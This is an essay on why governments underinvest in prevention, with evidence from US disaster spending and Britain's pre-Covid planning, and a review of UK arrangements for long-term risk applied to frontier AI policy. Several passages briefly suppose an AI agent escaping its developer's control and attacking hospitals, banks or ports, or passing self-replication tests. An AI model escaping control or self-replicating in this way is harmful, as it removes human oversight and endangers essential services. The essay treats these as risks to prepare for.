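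The burden, by contrast, falls immediately on people who know they are bearing it, such as a farmer who has to sell land for the barrier. He has a strong reason to complain, organise and change his vote. Far more people would benefit from the barrier, but each would gain only a little in an average year, and some cannot vote because they are children or not yet born.

Experts may also be wrong about the river. Waiting is sometimes sensible, because forecasts improve and a cheaper design may appear. But a minister can always ask for another study, so it is hard to tell a sensible delay from an evasive one. Waiting is only sensible if a clear warning is likely to come while there is still time to build.

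Finally, voters may want the barrier but doubt that it will be built. A later government could cancel the work or spend the money on something else, so voters have little reason to thank the present government for promising it.

### The political sum

A simple inequality combines these explanations. A government that cares only about votes will act if

p × s × B > C

where B is the number of votes it would gain with full credit for the benefit, p is the chance that it will still be in office when the benefit arrives, s is the share of the credit it will receive, and C is the number of votes the measure costs it today. Short terms of office lower p, and unseen success lowers s. Organised opponents raise C. B is lower if many of the people who benefit cannot vote, or if voters doubt that the benefit will come.

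In an invented example, a measure costs £100 million and will later save the country £1 billion. The government loses 100 votes for each £1 million of cost, and would win 100 votes for each £1 million of benefit if it got full credit. The measure would therefore lose it 10,000 votes and could win it 100,000. But the government has only a 40% chance of being in office when the benefit arrives, and voters will give it only 10% of the credit. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.1 × 100,000, or 4,000 votes. The government can therefore expect a net loss of 6,000 votes from a measure that saves the country ten times what it costs.

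The government would need a quarter of the credit to break even in votes. If the people who pay were well organised and it lost twice as many votes as a result, it would need half.

Similarly, a government that fails to prepare may be blamed and lose votes after a disaster, but only if it is still in office and voters believe it could have prevented the damage. The inequality shows only which way elections push ministers, who also care about the country and their own reputations and so may act differently.

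### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated how many votes American presidents' parties gain from spending on disasters. They combined county records of disaster damage and federal spending with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican would not distort the result.

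Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra calculated that one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet they estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. At the long-run return, the government in the invented example would break even if p × s were only about 7%. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

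Healy and Malhotra's results do not fit the usual idea of short-sightedness, although they called voters "myopic". Relief won about as many votes when the government spent it earlier in a term as in the year before an election. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term won no more votes than others, so the main problem was probably not that voters credited the wrong president. Voters may have been rewarding the payment more than the help, because relief won detectable votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it went to communities, for example to clear debris.

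The $15 figure is an average, so the next project would be worth less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Healy and Malhotra also could not measure news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness they had heard about. Two cases suggest that they might. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants for well-publicised local preparations, and the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better there than elsewhere between the 1996 and 2000 elections. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because those communities may have differed from others in ways they could not measure.

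Relief spending does not always win votes either. The US government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but voters had seen it mishandle the first days of the disaster, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections.

### Impatience or distrust?

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, found much more evidence that voters doubt long-term benefits will arrive than that they are impatient. A government can try to reduce doubt by making its promises more believable, whereas it can do little about impatience except look for measures that pay off sooner.

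In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) describe asking Americans about a reform of Social Security, the state pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much bigger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that the crisis would come in five years without the reform, and others read that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20% higher among those given the five-year version. But the date mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less to participants who were told that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". In later studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes if the law reserved the money for a particular purpose.

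The researchers randomly assigned the date each person read, but they could not randomly assign how much that person trusted the government. People with little trust may differ from others in ways that also affect their answers. A later survey experiment asked people to choose between policies. It found that people only slightly preferred quicker rewards, and that political trust made no difference to how much delay mattered.

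Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and found that patient people gave more to preparedness. This does not necessarily contradict Jacobs and Matthews, because standard questions about patience tend not to separate dislike of waiting from dislike of uncertainty, according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*.

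More surprisingly, they found that people who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparedness than anyone else. This was true whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on local disaster records. Information did affect opinion. One question described a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, and gave its price as $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support varied with the price, and did so in similar ways among supporters of both main parties. A minister who wants support for prevention may therefore do better to explain what a measure costs and achieves than to wait for a disaster to persuade people.

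These results come mainly from the United States, and British voters might respond differently. Jacobs (2016) also points out in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democracies vary a good deal in how much they invest for the long term. They all hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain why some prepare less than others.

### What Britain had planned for before Covid

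In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called that belief "dangerously mistaken" in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024).

The government had planned for influenza. Its 2019 risk assessment described a flu pandemic that could kill 820,000 people in Britain. It also described an outbreak of a new disease other than flu, but assumed that this would kill only about 200 people (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*). Covid was not influenza, but there had been more than 235,000 deaths involving it by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

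The plans also dealt mainly with treating the sick and managing deaths, because officials assumed that a pandemic would spread whatever they did. Britain had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, no plan for mass quarantine and no agreed policy on closing borders. It had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 and never updated, and ministers abandoned it when Covid arrived.

Officials had received warnings. In February 2016 they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, and listed 12 actions. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials did not complete one of them, a study of how South Korea had used quarantine against the disease. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands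 of a severe pandemic".

A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 and never met again. The board it set up to improve Britain's readiness did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, a pandemic flu exercise held in 2016.

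The theory of short-termism explains much of this. Leaving the European Union had a deadline and dominated politics, and voters would have noticed empty shelves within days if preparations had failed, whereas a pandemic might not have come for decades. Voters also could not punish ministers for ignoring warnings that the public had never heard. Even the body that represents English councils did not learn of the MERS exercise until autumn 2022.

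But Brexit was only part of the cause, because the work was already late and Hallett concluded it would have missed its deadline anyway. Some former ministers told her the Brexit preparations had helped Britain cope with Covid, partly by adding about 15,000 staff whom the government could move to other work.

Elections also do not explain why unelected officials and scientific advisers chose the wrong scenarios, which led the government to spend ten years preparing for the wrong disease. Hallett blamed groupthink, a confusing structure, staff turnover and a habit of writing documents instead of fixing problems. The official who ran the emergency planning office said it lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Some witnesses said nobody could have foreseen Covid, but Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

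### What the theory gets right about AI

AI policy since 2023 fits the theory in several ways. Ministers kept postponing the promised bill on frontier developers. It would have imposed immediate costs on known companies, while its main benefit would have been the absence of accidents. Ministers and Parliament did more for musicians and victims of sexual deepfakes, whose losses were easier to identify.

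The founding of AISI is harder to explain. Few voters were asking for it, and in November 2023 Sunak was well behind in the polls and had to hold an election within 15 months. His p was low, yet he acted. One answer is that he also had little to lose. No company had to change its products, and he got immediate attention as host of the Bletchley summit. The inequality can therefore explain why a government would found an institute before it passed a law. But this answer stretches the theory, because almost any decision looks rational afterwards if prestige counts as a benefit. Another possibility is that Sunak believed what the heads of the AI companies told him.

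The length of a Parliament also explains little of Labour's delay, because the party had a large majority and up to five years before the next election, which put it in a much better position than Sunak to wait for results. But technology secretaries changed so often that the minister who had to do the work was much less likely than the party to still be in office when the results came.

Voters were not the main obstacle either, since most wanted stricter regulation. C must also include the risks of losing investment and angering the US government. Distrust may become more important once a bill exists and voters, like the Americans in the Social Security experiment, learn what it would cost them.

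Government attention to AI grew in 2026 as the harm became easier to see, which the theory predicts. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, argued that it took the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. But Burnham had taken up the subject before the attack, and ministers, officials and foreign leaders had been pressing it on him. The inequality omits this kind of persuasion because it includes only what voters do.

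### If the danger is no longer distant

Some people would object that AI is not a long-term risk. If AI's cyber abilities kept doubling every four months, which nobody can guarantee, they would double eight times before the last possible date for the next election. Today's voters would be at risk, and the government that failed to prepare could still be in office to take the blame.

Even if progress is that fast, a shorter timescale removes only some of the reasons for delay, because it raises p but does not make prevention more visible. The American preparedness projects that finished within one presidential term still won no detectable votes. If a British law stopped an AI system from escaping control in 2028, voters might never know. A minister therefore has more reason to fear blame for a disaster than to expect thanks for preventing one, and may choose measures that show a quick response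 to the last incident.

Cyberattacks could take up attention that the risk of losing control of AI also needs. The inquiries Burnham ordered after the DWP attack were all about cyber security. The government could protect every department from hackers and still not know whether developers can control their next models.

Something similar happened in the United States after September 2001. Federal spending on preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, which was held the year before Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism.

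Burnham's guardrails and the new clause in the cyber bill both deal with loss of control, so Britain has not ignored it in the same way. Better cyber defences would also help against an escaped agent, which would have to break into the same systems as a hacker. They would help less against an AI that its own developer has trusted with access.

Public attention may not last long enough for slower work on control. In late 2006, more than a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large fall. The DWP attack was far milder than Katrina, and the Manchester summit will take place a year after it, so voters may have lost interest by then.

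## Arrangements meant to make government look further ahead

Public attention to a danger often fades before anyone has finished preparing for it. Britain has tried to keep governments working on such dangers through measures including official risk scores, legal targets, a commissioner for future generations, public panels and emergency exercises. All of these can help a minister who already wants to act, but a harder test is whether they could persuade one who doesn't.

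### How the National Risk Register scores a danger

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks and scenarios. Officials give each risk two scores, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
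|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood means the chance of the event happening within five years, or within two years for deliberate acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event excluding "highly unlikely extremes". A new pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill.

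The register deals with acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does its damage gradually, like climate change. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) describes 26 chronic risks and uses a different method from the register's. AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The register's 2026 edition added seven risks, including a cyberattack on data infrastructure and interference in British democracy, but not a loss of control of AI.

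An MP had asked for that in February. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already listed AI as a chronic risk, according to Hansard. He also pointed to the science department's separate register of AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament. However, Burnham abolished that department five months later.

"Chronic" is a reasonable label for AI's effects on jobs or public trust, but an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's computers would be an acute event by the government's definition.

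### Why an unprecedented danger scores badly

Officials must base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Such evidence is scarce for events that have never happened, and it can mislead when the next event is unlike the last, as it did before Covid, when officials planned mainly for influenza.

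The scales can also make a smaller risk look more serious than a larger one. Suppose officials believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI disaster will kill a million people in the next five years, and a 1 in 10 chance that a flood will kill 2,000. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives an average of 1,000 deaths for AI and 200 for the flood. But if officials rate both as catastrophic, both score 5 for impact, while the flood scores 4 for likelihood and AI scores 1. The impact score cannot go above 5, however many people die, so the flood looks more serious. Officials might even leave out the AI disaster as a highly unlikely extreme.

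Experts also disagree far more about AI than about floods. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over the decade is just over 5% in five years, which would put human extinction in the same square of the matrix as a new pandemic. Other researchers think the chance is close to zero, so an official who has to choose one number could defend almost any score.

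Several scenarios would show that uncertainty better than one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from disappointing progress to a take-off in which AI greatly increases economic growth but displaces many workers and poses severe risks. But the document is "not a statement of policy", so no department has to prepare for any of them. The government is also considering multiple scenarios for the risks in its main assessment, and changes to the method are due from 2027.

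### What the Lords recommended and what ministers adopted

A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. It concluded that the official system was too inflexible and that risk assessment was centralised and opaque, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting separate disasters and more into general resilience, which helps in any of them. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week can cope better with a hacker, a power cut or an escaped AI agent. This is good advice for dangers nobody can forecast, but it would limit the damage from an AI disaster without preventing one.

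In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the report. Since then, officials have begun to look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, rather than two, and a minister has begun to report to Parliament on resilience every year. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office tested a system of independent panels that will examine the government's plans for the worst crises. The committee had also wanted a chief risk officer with a separate office, but ministers appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office instead.

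Ministers have since partly undone one reform. In 2022 they gave long-term resilience its own directorate, separate from the unit that manages crises, but in 2025 they merged the two. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) presents the merger as a move towards practical results. In the following year the merged directorate dealt with storms, a heatwave, two terrorist attacks, outbreaks of meningitis and hantavirus, and the effects of a war in the Middle East. When a directorate has this many emergencies to manage, it can easily postpone preparing for disasters that may never happen.

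A high risk score does not oblige anyone to act. Before Covid, the government ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks, but ministers let preparations lapse. Moving loss of control of AI into the risk register would make a department responsible for it and include it in emergency planning, but a minister could keep postponing an AI bill.

### Legal targets and an independent watchdog

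The Climate Change Act 2008 legally requires ministers to cut Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050 and, on the way, to keep within "carbon budgets", which limit total emissions over five-year periods. Ministers set each budget about 12 years before it begins, which gives companies time to plan. It also makes an ambitious budget easier to agree, because the ministers who set it will probably have left office before it takes effect.

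The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends the size of each carbon budget. Ministers can choose a different figure but must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to reply by a fixed date.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran until the end of 2022, and its emissions are now about half what they were in 1990. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic also cut emissions, so not all of this progress is due to the Climate Change Act.

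The evidence is clearer that the Act can make ministers do something they would rather avoid. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because ministers had approved it without enough information about whether its policies would meet the targets. The court ruled against the replacement plan in May 2024, and ministers had to rewrite their plans both times. But the judges did not order them to adopt any particular policy, and the Act did not stop Sunak from delaying a ban on new petrol cars by five years in 2023.

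The Climate Change Committee also depends on politicians. Ministers appoint its chair, and from 2023 it had only an interim chair for about two years. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Climate Change Act.

Copying the Climate Change Act for AI would be difficult because AI risk has no unit of measurement equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The computing power used to train a model is measurable, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount, so a fixed cap would not hold the danger constant. Most training also takes place abroad, where Britain could not enforce a cap.

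Parliament could set targets for the government's own preparations instead. For example, it could require that by a set date every essential service be able to run for a week without its main computer systems. The 2030 target for protecting public bodies from known cyber weaknesses, which the government expects to miss, is only a policy. If it were law, someone could ask a court to make ministers produce a credible plan.

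A law could also require ministers to respond to a test result. For example, if AISI found that a model could complete an agreed set of self-replication tasks, ministers might have 90 days to publish a plan or explain why they did not need one. The main advantage over a dated target is that nobody would have to predict when AI would become dangerous. But Parliament would have to choose the tests in advance, and developers could dispute the results or refuse to provide the model.

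The annual report with a compulsory reply is the easiest part to copy. AISI has the expertise to write one, but it is part of the Cabinet Office and needs the companies' goodwill. A separate committee could more easily say that ministers were failing.

### A commissioner for future generations

Wales has a public official whose job is to speak for people not yet born. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the Welsh Government, councils, health boards and other public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions. These bodies set their own objectives, which must support seven national goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales.

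The Future Generations Commissioner can advise these bodies, review how they work and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, and must follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or find another way to meet their objectives. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

Supporters of the Act often mention a planned motorway around Newport, which the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled in June 2019. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed the road, but a planning inspector had recommended building it. The Act may have changed Drakeford's decision, but he cited both cost and environmental damage, and he might have cancelled the road anyway. When campaigners tried to use the Act in court to save a school, a judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let the case go ahead.

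Lord Bird, who co-founded the magazine The Big Issue, tried to pass a similar law for the whole United Kingdom. His private member's bill would have created a UK commissioner and given public bodies duties like those in Wales. The government never supported it, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2022. An all-party parliamentary group for future generations, set up in 2017 with help from Cambridge students, promoted the same cause. Like other such groups, it had no official powers, and it no longer exists.

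A UK commissioner could have asked publicly why loss of control was missing from the risk register, and ministers would have had to publish an answer. But the commissioner would have had to divide their time between AI, pensions, housing and climate change. The office would also have needed its own technical experts to challenge AISI or the companies. And if Hubinger is even roughly right, most of the people at risk are alive today, so "future generations" is an awkward description of them.

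### Citizens' assemblies and public panels

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who study a question and make recommendations. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries or public dialogues. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, is planning one on AI. NICE says participants will learn about the subject in depth, question experts who disagree with each other and then debate what to recommend. The results can differ from an opinion poll's because people have time to hear objections and change their minds.

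In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, helped run citizens' juries on AI in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They mostly preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator used the findings in the guidance it published the next year with the Alan Turing Institute. The juries had a modest effect, since the regulator had already decided to write the guidance and companies did not have to follow it.

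The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has also consulted the public for a national commission on AI in healthcare. The Health Foundation, a charity, ran the deliberative sessions, and 760 people and organisations answered a separate call for evidence. The MHRA (2026) reports that participants expected safety checks and human oversight, and supported monitoring AI products once they are in use. Such consultation can improve rules that a regulator already wants to write, but this example doesn't show whether a panel can influence a reluctant minister.

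Ireland is a better test. Its politicians had avoided changing abortion law for decades before a citizens' assembly recommended much wider access in 2017. Parliament had promised to consider the recommendations, and the government held a referendum in 2018, which the reformers won with 66% of the vote. The assembly had shown politicians that a cross-section of the public would accept the change.

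A citizens' assembly on frontier AI could determine how much risk the public will accept in return for the benefits, a question British ministers have left open. It would be less suited to judging whether a particular safety test works. It would also need ministers to promise a response, and a minister who wants to avoid the subject can decline to set up an assembly.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

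In most emergencies one government department takes the lead and coordinates the others. The UK Government's *The Little Amber Book* explains that the most serious crises go to COBR, the Cabinet Office's emergency meetings. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, a bank and a port on the same afternoon, this arrangement could be difficult to apply because three departments might each have a claim to lead.

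Officials began to address this in autumn 2026, through work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. If so, officials would need advance permission to disconnect systems, since the damage might be done before ministers had met.

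The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions gives some evidence that rehearsal helps. Burnham told MPs that the department had put "a well-rehearsed plan" into action, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Regular payments continued, but the department's online services were still down days later. The plan was also for a cyberattack on a single department.

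Ministers and senior officials can practise making decisions in a table-top exercise, where they talk through an invented crisis as it develops. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that AISI helped to develop for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet facing an AI crisis. The exercises used a method called "The Day After", in which players handle the crisis, then return to the present and decide how to prevent it or prepare for it. The second half is more useful for long-term policy because the players have just seen which powers they lacked.

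Britain also runs much larger exercises. In autumn 2025, every major part of government rehearsed a pandemic in Exercise Pegasus, over three main days. Early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and a full report was due that winter. In 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades*. Adding a scenario with an escaped AI agent would be a cheap way to find out who would take charge and whether anyone could contact the developer in time.

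Ministers ignored many of the lessons from the 2016 pandemic rehearsals. An AI exercise would put more pressure on them to act if the government had to publish the main findings, with the dangerous details removed, and later report what it had fixed.

### Could any of them have brought the AI bill forward?

Labour's promised bill on frontier developers is a fair test, because ministers in two Labour governments chose to put it off.

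| Arrangement | What it could have made ministers do | Who could have insisted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Record how serious they thought the danger was | Nobody |
| Climate-style Act | Publish a credible plan to meet a legal target | A court |
| Commissioner | Explain the delay in public | The commissioner, but without penalties |
| Citizens' assembly | Respond to its recommendations, if they had promised to | MPs and the press |
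| Emergency exercise | See which powers they lacked | Nobody, unless they published the findings |

Only a climate-style Act would have given someone outside government a legal way to challenge the delay. Even then, a court would probably have required a plan rather than a bill. Ministers who did not want to pass an AI bill would also hardly have wanted an Act that pressed them to produce one.

The Climate Change Act got round this problem because the parties were competing over the environment. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, had called for a climate bill in 2006, and only a handful of MPs voted against the final version. The parties are not yet competing over AI in this way.

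Peers could still win a smaller concession, as they did in 2025 when they secured a legal deadline for the copyright report. They could try to add a similar duty to another bill that ministers need, requiring an independent annual report on AI risk and a government reply by a fixed date.
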